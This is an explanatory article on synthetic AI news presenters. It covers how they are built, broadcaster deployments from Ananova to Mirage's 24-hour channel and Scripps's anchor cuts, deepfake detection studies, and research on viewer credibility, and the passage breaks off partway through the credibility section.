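# Synthetic News Presenters and the Disclosure of AI Delivery

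## What a synthetic news presenter is and how one is made

A news presenter, or anchor in American usage, delivers a news programme to its audience. Reading aloud is the most visible part of the job and possibly the easiest. Presenters also use their voice and face to show viewers how serious a story is. In TechRadar's *AI news anchors are exactly what you don't need*, a columnist remembers CBS anchor Walter Cronkite's joy at the moon landing and his grief when he had to confirm President Kennedy's death. Presenters also question guests and press them when an answer is evasive. They can correct mistakes on air, sometimes within the same sentence. Because presenters are publicly known, viewers know whom to blame if one misleads them, and that presenter has a job and a reputation to lose.

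A synthetic news presenter is a computer-generated face, voice or both that delivers news in place of a person. The press often calls it an "AI anchor". *AI presenting information* (Canavilhas, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) found eight names for it in the research literature and traced 20 cases in 14 countries between 2018 and 2024. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists two cases that study missed, the German local station STUDIO 47 and Canada's Weather Network.

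The software takes over the reading. How much of the rest of the job it takes over depends on the kind of presenter.

### Kinds of synthetic presenter

A replica presenter copies the face or voice of a real, identifiable person. Xinhua, China's state news agency, unveiled the first AI-generated replicas in 2018, and in 2020 the South Korean channel MBN made a replica of its anchor Kim Ju-ha from footage of her. A fictional presenter looks or sounds human but does not depict a real person. One example is "Marcus Sterling", one of four anchors that the New York video company Mirage generated for an experimental 24-hour broadcast in the summer of 2026.

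The line between the two is not always clear. YTN, another South Korean channel, made its two presenters by combining the faces of its own employees. An invented face can also resemble a real person by accident. *We tried different ways to create a virtual presenter* describes how the innovation lab of Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, chose a robot because such a resemblance might have violated that person's rights. Stylised figures like this robot form a separate class, since no viewer will mistake them for a human being.

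Presenters also differ in how much of a person they imitate. Some are only a voice. AIWNN, a radio station in Florida, broadcasts synthetic readings of press releases around the clock, according to the company announcement *AIWNN Launches Fully Autonomous AI-Driven News Radio Station* (Digital Media Net, 2026). Others have a face, a torso and gestures, but often little else. The journalist Konrad (2026), in *I Went On An AI Show*, an account of being a guest on Mirage's channel, remarks that one of its anchors had no legs and so could never leave her desk.

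For accountability, the most important difference between synthetic presenters is the source of their words. Nearly all the presenters that Canavilhas and colleagues describe read an existing text, but an interactive presenter generates its answers during the conversation. In August, Synthesia (2026), a British maker of video avatars, introduced an interactive replica of its head of corporate affairs in its own press office. The replica answers questions live, using information from a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). The following month a TechCrunch reporter tried a Synthesia copy of himself, and the summary in InternetUA's *У Нью-Йорку створили інтерактивний аватар журналіста* (2026) describes the software. One model turns the spoken question into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third model speaks it while a video model animates the face. Synthesia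 had limited this avatar to the contents of a single article, and when the reporter asked about his private life, its reply returned to the article.

An editor can approve every word of a fixed script before anyone hears it, but an interactive presenter generates its answers as it goes, so the editor can approve only the limits on what it may say.

But a presenter that appears to hold a conversation may not be interactive. Konrad's interview with Marcus Sterling looked like a conversation, but an avatar also stood in for Konrad, who had approved the whole script in advance. When his avatar made a joke about Mazdas, the host stared blankly. Mirage's chief executive, Gaurav Misra, told Konrad that the avatar is "really good at talking, but it's not as good at listening".

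### AI delivery and AI writing

The term "synthetic presenter" describes how news is delivered, whoever wrote it. Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026) reports that "Walter", an AI agent, has published thousands of articles for an Alaska news outlet since it started in 2026, but these have no presenter. AIWNN uses a synthetic voice to read press releases in their original wording, and no editor chooses among them. Alice, the synthetic presenter of the Zimbabwean outlet CITE, reads articles that human editors have selected. The Russian broadcaster Svoye TV used neural networks to create both a weather presenter and her script. A human anchor may also read a chatbot's draft without viewers being able to tell.

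Accounts of Channel 1, a Los Angeles start-up, show how easily people confuse AI that presents the news with AI that produces it. Three sources agree that its anchors are synthetic but disagree about how the news is produced. A researcher quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) calls it "a completely A.I. newsroom", in which AI gathers and produces the news as well as presenting it. Canavilhas and colleagues report that humans review its output. TechRadar's columnist describes a company that packages the work of human journalists.

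AI delivery can mislead an audience about who is speaking, while AI writing can mislead it about what happened. The EU's AI Act has one disclosure rule for deep fakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people or things and would falsely appear authentic, and a different rule for published text. Audiences also seem to distinguish between AI delivery and AI writing. The review of earlier studies in *AI anchors from a uses and gratifications perspective* (Niu, Zainudin and Kamarudin, 2026) reports doubts about the truth of news that algorithms produce, whereas reactions to an AI anchor depend partly on how human its voice and gestures are.

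### Ananova

Synthetic newscasters existed before today's AI presenters. Ananova, a green-haired 3D character belonging to the Press Association, the British news agency, read its first bulletin on the web on 19 April 2000, according to Guinness World Records' *First virtual newscaster*. Canavilhas and colleagues give 2001, but Frost (2000), in *A natural voice for a computer*, described the service in a magazine column for July and August 2000, so the earlier date must be right. A Scottish games developer, Digital Animation, built the face, and Design Week's *Virtual newscaster goes on air* credits the company with a program that isolated every muscle. The voice came from RealSpeak, a commercial text-to-speech product; making such a voice took about a month. The software could not tell which stories were sad, so someone coded each one for tone and facial expression, as Stanford University's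 *Move over, Dan Rather* notes. Ananova was promoted as a source of live news around the clock, as synthetic presenters still are. It also drew complaints that are still common, with News On 6's *Ananova* finding the face jerky and the voice rather like a robot's. The publishing director told Design Week that Ananova "was not designed to replace TV newsreaders". The character was retired in 2004.

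### One minute of news, step by step

Suppose a regional broadcaster wants a 60-second bulletin for its website, which is about 150 words at an ordinary reading pace. The bulletin will cover a council vote to close a bridge, a house fire that killed two people, and a forecast of rain.

The first step is the script, which a journalist can write or a language model can draft from notes or agency copy. In *Explainer Videos, Crafted by Humans and Machines*, Plaum, Stracke and Giefer (2026) describe using a language model for this at DW. They gave Anthropic's model Claude a detailed prompt, notes and links, got back "decent, but imperfect" scripts, and needed two or three rounds of editing by hand. Whoever edits the script controls this step, and the danger is factual error. Mirage started from good material, licensing its facts from a newswire and matching each line of script to a shot. Even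 so, Konrad reports, the team was surprised by how many mistakes the drafts contained. A model given accurate agency copy can still write, for example, that a bridge will be demolished when the council only voted to close it.

Next, software turns the script into speech. Older systems joined fragments of recorded speech, while current ones use neural networks trained on many hours of recordings. The broadcaster can rent a stock voice or clone a real one. Synthesia recorded about two minutes of the TechCrunch reporter to make a clone. The newsroom controls the text and the choice of voice, and it can mark words for emphasis, as the DW team did, but the model generates the rest of the performance. It isn't always clear whose model produced a voice. Mirage credits its own audio system for the voices on its channel, while Konrad reports that the anchors' voices came from a Google one.

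Synthetic speech can obviously fail by mispronouncing a village's name, but a subtler failure is reading a story about a fire in the same tone as one about rain. Mirage concedes that the most consistent technical criticism of its broadcast was that every sentence had equal weight and pauses fell at regular intervals instead of where the meaning called for them. Critics cited in *Communicative roles in human-anchored and AI-presented news commentary short videos* likewise complain of a delivery with "no rhythm, pace, or emphasis". A synthetic presenter therefore loses much of Cronkite's part of the job at the speech step.

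The next step is to make the face. Lip-sync software takes existing video of someone talking and a new audio track, and generates a version in which the mouth fits the new words. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* names lip-syncs and face-swaps as two of the most popular forms of impersonation. Other tools animate a still picture, or build a 3D model and drive it with visemes, the mouth shapes that go with particular speech sounds. To make a replica, the company usually wants to film the subject in person. OODA Loop's *Synthesia’s AI clones are more expressive than ever* includes a reporter's account of standing under studio lights in London and reading a script from an autocue into a large camera.

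A lot can go wrong with a face, because the model has to estimate its shape, motion, lighting and texture and then keep all of that in time with the sound. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) lists the usual traces: odd shading, bad edges, unnatural facial movement, a mouth out of step with the speech. DW ran into several problems of its own when it tried four ways of building its robot:

- An image-to-video service, D-ID, produced lips that sometimes drifted out of sync, and non-human faces confused the animation. DW dropped it in the end for legal reasons, since the terms of service fell short of its standards on copyright, usage and data protection.
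- A combination of 3D modelling, animation software and a synthetic voice gave flawless results and took far too long.
- A game engine could not export the mouth shapes, which left the presenter without facial expressions.
- An app that the team wrote itself turned a typed script into a finished clip. This one survived, and later hosted the 2026 explainers.

Long programmes bring another problem, drift, in which the face slowly stops matching the person it started as. Drift matters little in a one-minute bulletin. The newsroom has little control over the face. It picks the figure and can reject a bad take, but the supplier's model determines how the eyebrows move while the presenter announces two deaths.

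Producers add the studio, captions and pictures around the presenter. Generative tools are of limited help here. Plaum and colleagues tried several to liven up a robot on a plain green screen, then went back to storyboards, free image libraries and ordinary editing software. Mirage composited its tickers and quote cards with its own graphics engine. This is routine production work under a producer's control, but ordinary errors still get through. One Mirage caption identified a woman at a protest as the President of the United States.

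Someone should then watch the finished segment, though software can do some of the checking. Before a segment aired, Mirage ran automatic checks for frozen frames, sound out of step with the picture, the timing at the end of speech and rights to the footage. These checks would not detect that the council had in fact voted to keep the bridge open. Only a person who knows the story will catch that kind of error, and Mirage's staff caught all but two of the factual errors in its scripts. A broadcaster also exercises its editorial responsibility at this step, meaning effective control over what it selects and publishes, and the duty to answer for it. AIWNN has dropped this step and says so in its advertising.

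Finally, the broadcaster publishes the bulletin with subtitles and, if it follows rules like DW's, a label. A label is a notice, which viewers can see or hear unaided, that AI made or altered the content. The file may also carry a machine-readable mark, which is a watermark or metadata that software can detect and viewers normally don't notice. The main problem at this stage is that the clip goes out of date, for example when it keeps playing after the bridge has reopened. A human presenter would mention the reopening in the next bulletin without anyone having to plan for it, but a synthetic one needs a new script, and all the steps above must be repeated. Mirage corrected its two errors within the hour, in posts on X, the social network that carried the stream.

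The best current cost figure comes from Mirage, which spent about $50,000 on model use for its 24 hours, or roughly $35 for our one-minute bulletin. That excludes the newswire licence and the staff who fixed the scripts. Konrad points out that a channel running at that rate would spend more than a million dollars a month. Mirage expects to make its avatars ten to fifteen times cheaper in the coming months. If the whole bill fell that far, the bulletin would cost between two and four dollars. Simple versions have been cheap for years. LAist reported that in early 2023 the business professor Ethan Mollick made a video of himself, with an AI script and a cloned voice, in eight minutes for a few dollars.

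The time needed to make a presenter depends on how much is ready beforehand. In a study described by the Reynolds Journalism Institute, young adults, most of whom had never seen an AI presenter, made one within 20 minutes using stock faces and voices. Synthesia took several days to make the TechCrunch replica. DW's short season of explainers took more time and money than its makers had planned. STUDIO 47 uses one system for text generation, speech, editing and output. Its editor-in-chief estimates that this saves around 40 per cent of time-consuming routine work, according to ZENIT, but the figure covers the whole workflow, not just the presenter.

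These savings look smaller when compared with a lean human operation than with a full studio crew. NewscastStudio's *Anchor produces and directs her own ‘incredibly stressful’ streaming newscast* (2026) shows Caroline Collins, an anchor at the Texas station KRIV, producing and directing her own streaming newscast.

### The copy of Anderson Cooper

The best-documented early replica is a deepfake of the CNN anchor Anderson Cooper, made by Matyas Bohacek, then a first-year computer science student, and his adviser Hany Farid. They published their account as *The making of an AI news anchor—and its implications* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They wanted to find out whether an average programmer could make a convincing deepfake or whether it still took a Hollywood studio with a large training set. They used only open-source tools, a limited amount of data from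 the internet and a consumer laptop, according to the abstract of a talk on the project, *From Open-Source to Primetime* (2024). The work took a few weeks. The replica was good enough to open a prime-time show on CNN, as they described in an interview with *Science*, *Making a digital dupe of Anderson Cooper* (Dickman, Farid and Bohacek, 2023).

This shows fairly decisively that a famous presenter can be copied using material from the internet, without having to sit for the copy. It is weaker evidence that making one is easy, because "an average programmer" does not usually have one of the world's best-known deepfake researchers as an adviser.

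The tools have improved a great deal since then. An expert writing in Fortune (2025) describes video models that separate a person's identity from their motion, so that the same movements can drive different faces, and that no longer produce the flicker and warping around the eyes and jaw that used to reveal fakes. A few seconds of audio is now enough for a convincing voice clone. Farid told Science Friday that in his laboratory's tests, people do no better than chance at telling real still images from fake ones and cannot tell a cloned voice from the original. He described video as "close behind".

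Recent tests on video mostly support him, though sound complicates the findings. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 clips, half of them real, and got 60 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised only 43 per cent of the clips generated from a text prompt, but 79 per cent of those animated from a still image, which is probably the closest of the three methods tested to how a cheap news avatar works. They also mistook real footage for AI about a third of the time. These tests were not specifically about newsreaders, and the generators, including Google's Veo 3, are no longer the newest.

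*BabelFake* (2026) tested something closer to a presenter talking to camera. Fluent speakers of the relevant languages judged 38 to 44 per cent of lip-synced videos to be real, depending on the tool, compared with 88 per cent of genuine videos. When the fake kept the speaker's authentic audio, the share judged real rose from 38 to 63 per cent for one lip-sync tool and from 27 to 67 per cent for another, so with those two tools a synthetic voice made the fake much easier to spot. This is in tension with the claim that cloned voices are already indistinguishable from real ones. Perhaps a voice that passes in a short audio clip fails once listeners can compare it with a face, or perhaps the voice models are weaker in some of the languages. The result is consistent with the reaction of Mirage's audience, who noticed the cadence.

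## What commercial and public-service broadcasters have put on air

A voice that attentive listeners can recognize as synthetic may still be good enough for a broadcaster, depending on what the broadcaster wants it for. Some outlets wanted cheaper or round-the-clock bulletins. Others wanted to reach people in more languages, or to look modern and attract younger viewers. Outlets tend to list all these aims in their press releases, though most prioritized one.

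### Twenty cases and a favourable verdict

A mapping study by Canavilhas and colleagues identified 20 cases. On 7 May 2025 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic papers, in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The English searches found 25 papers, the Spanish searches one and the Portuguese searches none. They then followed the references in those 26 papers, often to press reports, to find the cases. South Korea had four. China, Mexico and England had two each, although one of the English cases is Elaph, an Arabic newspaper with offices in London. Eleven of the 20 cases date from 2023.

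The outlets' most common reasons were efficiency, personalisation and innovation. In practice, efficiency meant having a presenter on air all day without hiring anyone, personalisation mostly meant offering more languages, and innovation mostly meant reaching younger viewers. Canavilhas and colleagues conclude that the potential benefits for breaking news and for programmes aimed at small linguistic or thematic audiences "seem to outweigh the risks", which human supervision can reduce. They also think job losses are unlikely, because the outlets in their sample described the technology as a way to relieve overworked staff or fill niches.

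This is a reasonable reading of what the outlets said at launch, but it is weak evidence of what happened next. Canavilhas and colleagues do not follow the cases up. Some of the 20 had barely begun. Reuters had a prototype sports presenter, made with Synthesia in 2020, and Kuwait News was still testing its presenter, Fedha. Six of the cases rest on a single 2024 article by Fitria. To support the claim that the investment will pay off in the medium term, Canavilhas and colleagues cite two papers from 2018 and 2020, whose titles concern sports journalism and the fight against disinformation. Both papers came out before 16 of the 20 presenters existed.

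### Bulletins that cost less or never stop

MBN tried to get more airtime from Kim Ju-ha by using a replica that fills in when she is unavailable. Kim is a celebrity in South Korea with a crowded schedule, and getting her ready for the camera takes a team of people, according to *Transforming News Production*, an article by DeepBrain AI, the company that built the replica.

The company, then trading as Moneybrain, announced that MBN had used the replica on its website more than twice a day from 21 September to 14 October (Moneybrain, 2020). The replica reached television on 6 November, when it talked with the real Kim on the prime-time programme MBN News 8 (ARY News, *South Korea's TV channel unveils Al news anchor*, 2020). CNN (2020) reported that it delivered the main news briefing on MBN's online channels four times a day. It was trained on ten hours of video of Kim, and 80 Level's *AI-Powered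 News Anchor From South Korea Can Work 24/7* presented its ability to work around the clock as its selling point.

A reporter at MBN still wrote the script, based on the day's major events, so the broadcaster saved money on the anchor rather than on the reporting. Viewers who heard a mistake could complain to the same newsroom as before.

The amount it saved is much harder to establish. DeepBrain AI's *Save time and reduce production costs by simplifying your media news workflow* claims a cut of more than 70 per cent in production costs, but for a different customer, the South Korean cable company LG HelloVision, where DeepBrain AI's copies of well-known anchors cover 27 stations. The seller is the only source for this figure and gives no baseline, so the saving could be on studio recording alone or on the much larger cost of a whole newsroom.

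SBS, another South Korean broadcaster, went a step further in 2023 with Zae-In, a fictional presenter whose face the technology company Pulse9 generated using deepfake techniques. Using a fictional presenter avoids scheduling conflicts and contract renegotiations. Zae-In presented the news for five months, according to Canavilhas and colleagues, who give neither viewing figures nor a reason the run ended. It may simply have been an experiment.

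The Los Angeles start-up Channel 1 had the most ambitious plan. Its founders, Adam Mosam and Scott Zabielski, released a showcase episode in December 2023. IBTimes UK's *Channel 1 Unveils Its First Demo Episode With Fully AI-Generated News Anchors* reports that they intended to translate every video into several languages, tailor the output to each viewer's interests, and use AI to help choose stories. The channel would have been free to watch on ad-supported streaming services, and TweakTown's *US news station announces it'll be the first to use AI-generated TV* names Crackle, Tubi and Pluto as candidates.

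There is a good argument for a synthetic presenter here, because a human anchor can record a few bulletins but not ten thousand slightly different ones. Canavilhas and colleagues list Channel 1 as a company that uses AI anchors for all its content. That was true of its demo, but it is unclear whether the company ever launched a regular service.

### One bulletin for each audience

When tvOne, one of Indonesia's leading private broadcasters, introduced the AI presenters Sasya, Nadira and Bhoomi in 2023, it cited the country's more than 300 ethnic groups. Each presenter's look is meant to reflect a different part of the population. The three present news on a dedicated Instagram account in several languages, including Javanese and Sundanese. This is a sensible use of the technology, since a national channel is unlikely to hire a newsreader for every regional language, but it is modest compared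 with the aim of reflecting Indonesia's diversity. Canavilhas and colleagues report no figures for how many Javanese or Sundanese speakers watched.

India Today Group's Sana, which appeared on its channel Aaj Tak the same year, speaks several languages and gives updates several times a day. *Fake Newscasters*, a newsletter item that relays reporting by Nikkei Asia, says that Indian broadcasters in general have embraced synthetic presenters and that channels elsewhere in Asia increasingly rely on them. In 2024 the Saudi channel Asharq News made a replica of its presenter Hadil Eleyan that can also present in several languages. If a replica like this spoke a language that the presenter does not, she could not check what she appeared to be saying.

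Public-service broadcasters have also used AI in audio. The BBC has an AI-generated football podcast, My Club Daily, which gives fans news about their own club, and in 2023 a Swiss public broadcaster aired voice clones of its real radio hosts. Andrew Deck of Harvard's Nieman Lab gives both examples in NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025). The article is about the Washington Post, which had begun to offer AI-made podcasts personalised for each listener and faced complaints about their accuracy. The Post corrects stories that contain errors, and its staff union asked why journalists should support technology "held to a different, lower standard".

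The union had noticed a problem that affects all synthetic presenters. Human supervision is supposed to make them safe. An editor can listen to one bulletin before it goes out, and probably to one in each of five languages if she has colleagues who speak them. She cannot listen to a separate podcast for every subscriber, so the more personalised the product becomes, the less of it anyone checks.

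Cheap delivery also doesn't produce any reporting. The Daily News Now!, an AI-generated podcast network, has at least 433 shows and publishes about 11,000 episodes a day, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Indicator found almost 30 episodes of one show, Durham News Today, on top of those already identified, that appeared to borrow heavily from the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper in Durham, North Carolina. They typically came out about 15 minutes after the students' articles went online. Bill Adair, a Duke journalism professor, at first thought a local entrepreneur made the show. The network claims millions of listeners a month, which nobody outside it has confirmed.

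### Novelty and younger viewers

The Greek public broadcaster ERT launched Hermes in 2023 to innovate and improve audience engagement. Kuwait News, a digital newspaper, introduced Fedha the same year to read bulletins on its social media accounts. Its deputy editor-in-chief, Abdullah Boftain, said the aim was to modernise the presentation of news in Kuwait. Elaph wanted its presenter, Hala Al Wardi, to attract a younger and more diverse audience. YTN unveiled its two presenters during its 30th anniversary celebrations, which suggests that publicity was at least part of the aim.

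These launches are hard to judge because their goals are so loose. A broadcaster that wants to appear innovative succeeds as soon as newspapers cover the launch, even if nobody is watching a month later. None of these outlets seems to have published audience figures from before and after its launch.

The Mexican media company Grupo Fórmula created NAT, a synthetic presenter, to attract young audiences and move them from traditional media to streaming. NAT started with general news and then switched to entertainment. Grupo Fórmula also has synthetic presenters for politics (SOFI) and sport (MAX), so it had not given up on news, and the switch may simply have been a way to divide subjects among the presenters. It may also have been a partial retreat, since stiffness and mistakes matter less in entertainment.

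### Mirage's 24 hours

Of the experiments, Mirage's simulated news channel has the clearest numbers on novelty. Mirage is a video company demonstrating its own models, not a broadcaster, but its channel stayed on air without a break, which is what broadcasters say synthetic presenters are for.

Its four anchors presented more than 100 segments and interviewed guests including the newsletter writer Lenny Rachitsky and Billy McFarland, organiser of the Fyre Festival. All the guests were replicas speaking from scripts approved in advance, as in Konrad's interview. Konrad, who was not paid, had let Mirage use his likeness and had given it links to a few real interviews.

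Unplanned things can normally happen in a news interview, such as a guest refusing to answer and the anchor asking again. That was impossible here, so viewers saw something closer to a scripted performance of an interview. Konrad himself thought both parties seemed low in energy. All the guests had consented and a notice stayed on screen throughout, and he reports no cases of viewers being misled, which counts in Mirage's favour.

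Konrad reports a cumulative audience of about 60,000, while Mirage says more than 50,000 and adds that the stream generated over 3 million impressions. Mirage's chief executive told Konrad that the channel overtook two live technology shows with human hosts after a few hours. But viewers watched for only around a minute on average.

Sixty thousand viewers watching for one minute each makes 1,000 hours of viewing. Over a day, that is an average of about 42 people at any moment, though there were usually fewer because the audience peaked at the start, at about 5 p.m. and at the end. The models alone cost roughly $50 per hour watched. Mirage expects a 10- to 15-fold cut, which would bring this down to between $3 and $5, still a lot for a viewer who leaves after a minute. Mirage conceded that "the novelty stopped the scroll, the storytelling did not."

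The format surely explains some of this. People scrolling past a live stream on X watch differently from people who sit down for the evening news, and a new human-led channel might also have lost most of them quickly. Without such a channel for comparison, it is impossible to tell from the one-minute figure how much of the problem was the anchors.

### American local news in 2026

The financial argument for synthetic presenters is most pressing in local television in the United States. The share of American adults who prefer television for local news fell from 41 per cent in 2018 to 34 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *The Briefing*. Stations are looking for ways to produce newscasts with fewer people.

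KSAT, an ABC affiliate in San Antonio, planned a 14 September launch for "The Rundown", a half-hour programme at 1 p.m., on air and streaming. The Desk's *Texas TV station KSAT to use artifical intelligence "anchor" voices* (2026), published six days earlier, describes a programme with no studio anchor to introduce each report. Reporters mostly present their own stories from the field, a human forecaster does the weather live, and an AI-generated voice reads some of the teases, the short lines that tell viewers what is coming next. KSAT had already tried the format in a limited way in a 5:30 p.m. newscast that it streams online.

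KSAT presented the programme as a way to distribute more of its local reporting. The Desk plausibly interprets the wider industry's motive as saving on staff, but KSAT has not given a figure for any savings. The Desk does not report who writes the teases or whether the voice is labelled. The programme is an extra newscast after the existing noon one, so it did not obviously replace an anchor, although a few years ago a new newscast would probably have had an anchor.

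The E.W. Scripps Company, which owns dozens of local stations, tested an AI voice at its Buffalo station, WKBW, during the Hollywood strikes of 2023. The station used the voice over some national stories in its 12:30 p.m. newscast and displayed the words "AI-generated voice" at the top of the screen. Viewers noticed and worried, and the test ended. Scripps said it would evaluate the results before deciding on a policy, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

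In August 2026 WMAR, the Scripps station in Baltimore, removed the anchors from two of its newscasts, including the one at 11 p.m., without replacing them. The newscasts opened with the weather, followed by prerecorded reports joined by graphics, with some dead air before the advertisements, according to NewscastStudio's *Baltimore Scripps station airing anchor-less newscasts* (2026). Scripps is introducing the format in about a dozen smaller markets first. WMAR's other newscasts kept their anchors at that point, but The Baltimore Banner reported that the morning pair then said goodbye to viewers. The station laid off more than a dozen producers, anchors and photographers that month.

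Once reporters introduce their own stories, the anchor's remaining job is to link them. In Baltimore, Scripps uses graphics and occasional silence for this, while KSAT in San Antonio uses a synthetic voice for part of the job. Viewers may well prefer the voice, since The Desk says the community widely panned the Baltimore relaunch. But a broadcaster choosing between a human and an AI anchor can also use neither, which is cheaper.

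Entravision, a Spanish-language media company, added a synthetic figure to programmes that already had human presenters. LIA, short for Latina Inteligencia Artificial, joined the company's new national streaming service, Entravision AHORA, in September. LIA appears with four human anchors, Lourdes Del Río, Jorge Viera, Norma Ribeiro and Eduardo Padilla (McGuff, 2026, *AI news anchor and DJ are here*), and supplies weather updates, data graphics, election results and explanations. Entravision says that LIA will complement journalists without replacing them, and that Viera remains the "trusted editorial voice" of the broadcast.

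In principle, a human beside LIA can correct mistakes on air, a function of the anchor that a fully synthetic bulletin loses. But the human has to notice them first. Entravision promises "real-time" information, and a wrong election result could air live before anybody in the studio has checked it. It is unclear from the press release whether LIA reads scripts or generates her own sentences, which affects who could catch such an error.

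Entravision seems pleased with synthetic talent. In August it extended a radio show co-hosted by Geraldine "GeeGee" Guzman and an AI personality called Coyotec to five more markets, a few months after its debut in Los Angeles. The expansion is mild evidence of commercial success, but McGuff gives no audience figures for either LIA or Coyotec.

### What became of them

The table covers the deployments with enough detail to compare. An outlet marked "Not reported" in the script or label column may still have had an editor or a label.

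| Outlet and presenter | Country | Year | Type | Who writes the script | Labelled | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBN, Kim Ju-ha | South Korea | 2020 | Replica | A reporter | "AI Anchor" in a programme title | Online daily in late 2020; unclear since |
| SBS, Zae-In | South Korea | 2023 | Fictional | Not reported | Not reported | Ended after five months |
| Scripps, WKBW | US | 2023 | Voice only | Not reported | Yes, on screen | Test ended in 2023 |
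| Channel 1 | US | 2023 | Face and voice | Accounts differ | Not reported | Demo released; regular service unclear |
| tvOne, Sasya, Nadira and Bhoomi | Indonesia | 2023 | Three characters | Not reported | ".ai" in the account name | Unclear |
| India Today, Sana | India | 2023 | Fictional | Not reported | Not reported | Unclear |
| ERT, Hermes (public service) | Greece | 2023 | Fictional | Not reported | Not reported | Unclear |
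| Kuwait News, Fedha | Kuwait | 2023 | Fictional | Not reported | Not reported | In testing when last described |
| Grupo Fórmula, NAT | Mexico | 2024 | Fictional | AI, with human curation | Not reported | Moved from news to entertainment |
| Mirage, four anchors | US | 2026 | Fictional, with replica guests | AI, corrected by staff | Yes, on every frame | Ended after 24 hours, as planned |
| KSAT, "The Rundown" | US | 2026 | Voice only | Not reported | Not reported | Launch set for 14 September 2026 |
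| Entravision, LIA | US | 2026 | Fictional, beside human anchors | Not reported | AI in her full name | Introduced in September 2026 |

The longest run with a stated length is Zae-In's five months. This does not show that the other presenters failed, because outlets have good reason to announce a launch but little reason to announce that a presenter has stopped or is still reading the news three years later. Sana, for example, may still be on air. The list is probably biased towards launches, and the most one can say is that well-documented endings outnumber well-documented successes.

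The two uses that Canavilhas and colleagues single out as beneficial look different after a year. In breaking news, a synthetic presenter shortens the time between a finished script and a finished video, but most of the delay comes earlier. *When an AI news site breaks a story* (Roush, 2026) relays a Wired journalist's account of how the magazine lost a story by more than three hours to RuntimeWire, a site with no human writers and no presenter. RuntimeWire was faster because it automated the reporting and writing, where factual errors get in, and a synthetic presenter would only have added a step.

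The case for synthetic presenters is stronger when the audience is small. Nobody lost an anchor's job when tvOne began to present news in Sundanese on Instagram, and Mirage's chief executive is right that there is not enough money "to do everything in a broadcast style". Konrad still thinks AI channels could be useful for road closures, rubbish collection and minor sports, though he left his own interview with more respect for human presenters. But somebody has to gather that information. Where a newsroom already does, a synthetic presenter can bring its reporting to more people. Without that reporting, the likely result is something like Durham News Today.

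Canavilhas and colleagues thought it unlikely that a large broadcaster would let its anchors go, and of their expectations this one has proved the least accurate. Scripps has cut 432 positions and 126 open roles this year, reducing its workforce by 12 per cent, and its chief executive, Adam Symson, wants an "AI-powered broadcast journalism company", according to TheWrap's *E.W. Scripps to Become an ‘AI-Powered Broadcast Journalism Company’ After Sweeping Layoffs*. In a memo obtained by the media newsletter Status, he wrote that the round-the-clock local streams would expand over time to all the company's stations. Avatars are not to blame for the cuts, since the Baltimore newscasts have none, but Scripps shows that a large broadcaster will let its anchors go when it thinks it can.

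The same dispute can arise at an outlet that never had anchors. The Garden Island, the only daily newspaper on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, used two AI newscasters, James and Rose, to turn its articles into video with software from Caledo, an Israeli start-up. 404 Media's *Historic Newspaper Uses Janky AI Newscasters Instead of Human Journalists* reports that the journalists' union objected, calling the practice "digital colonialism" and accusing the owners of replacing journalists with AI. The owners could answer that the paper had no anchors to replace, but the union was presumably concerned about the people who would otherwise have been hired to make the videos. The same concern applies to KSAT's new half-hour.

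## Do viewers find synthetic presenters less credible than human ones?

KSAT and The Garden Island save money on presenters only as long as their audiences keep believing the news. Researchers distinguish source credibility, which is how believable the presenter seems, from message credibility, which is how believable the report seems. A viewer can find one credible without the other. For example, someone might find an avatar creepy but still take an umbrella because it forecast rain.

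Most experiments have a human and a synthetic presenter deliver the same script, show each version to a different randomly chosen group, and ask both groups to rate what they saw or heard. The synthetic presenter usually scores lower, mostly by a modest amount. But nearly all of these experiments used technology far worse than what broadcasters can rent today.

### Four theories with different answers

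In 1996, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed the media equation, the theory that people treat media as if they were real people, usually without meaning to. Kim, Xu and Merrill (2022), in *Man vs. machine*, recount some of the evidence. People rated a computer more kindly if they had already used it, and found a computer with a male voice more dominant and credible than one with a female voice. If the theory is right, viewers will judge a synthetic newsreader much as they judge a human one, and a competent one should lose little credibility for being synthetic.

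Another theory is that synthetic presenters have an advantage because people assume machines are objective and have no agenda, a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic. Research on written news gives this theory some support. According to *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, readers perceived AI journalists as less biased than human ones but trusted the humans more. People's expectations of machines also seem to depend on the task. When researchers at Penn State showed 291 Americans posts that carried a fact-check by either an AI system or a person, participants thought AI was good at spotting suspicious wording and people were better at corroborating evidence from several sources.

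The uncanny valley is the best-known reason to expect viewers to find synthetic presenters less credible. People like an artificial figure more as it comes to resemble a human, until the resemblance is close enough that small flaws stand out and the figure becomes unsettling. *Research on the uncanny valley effect in artificial intelligence news anchors* (2024) places AI anchors in the valley, because viewers noticed minor defects, found the anchor eerie and formed no emotional bond with it.

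Finally, trust may grow with familiarity, so any penalty for synthetic presenters might wear off. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which people expected to feel less connected to a robot than to a human, but felt more connected to the robot after interacting with it. Xu, a co-author, had earlier found that people with experience of robots responded well to a machine voice, while people without it responded well to a human one.

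These theories disagree most about what happens as the technology improves. Under the media equation, the credibility gap should close as voices and faces get better. If there is an uncanny valley, a somewhat better avatar may do worse than a cartoon, and only a nearly perfect one will avoid this. The machine heuristic applies only when viewers know they are watching a machine, so a perfect imitation would lose whatever benefit it brings. Familiarity depends more on time on air, or on a face viewers already know, than on the quality of the software.

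### A computer voice reads the weather

Kim and colleagues used radio so that the presenter's looks could not affect the ratings. They had 146 undergraduates at a large American university listen to a short item on preparing for severe weather. Of these, 74 heard a professional newscaster read it, and 72 heard Samantha, a stock Mac voice set to 200 words a minute to match the newscaster's pace. On a 7-point scale, listeners rated the newscaster's credibility at 5.58 and Samantha's at 5.18.

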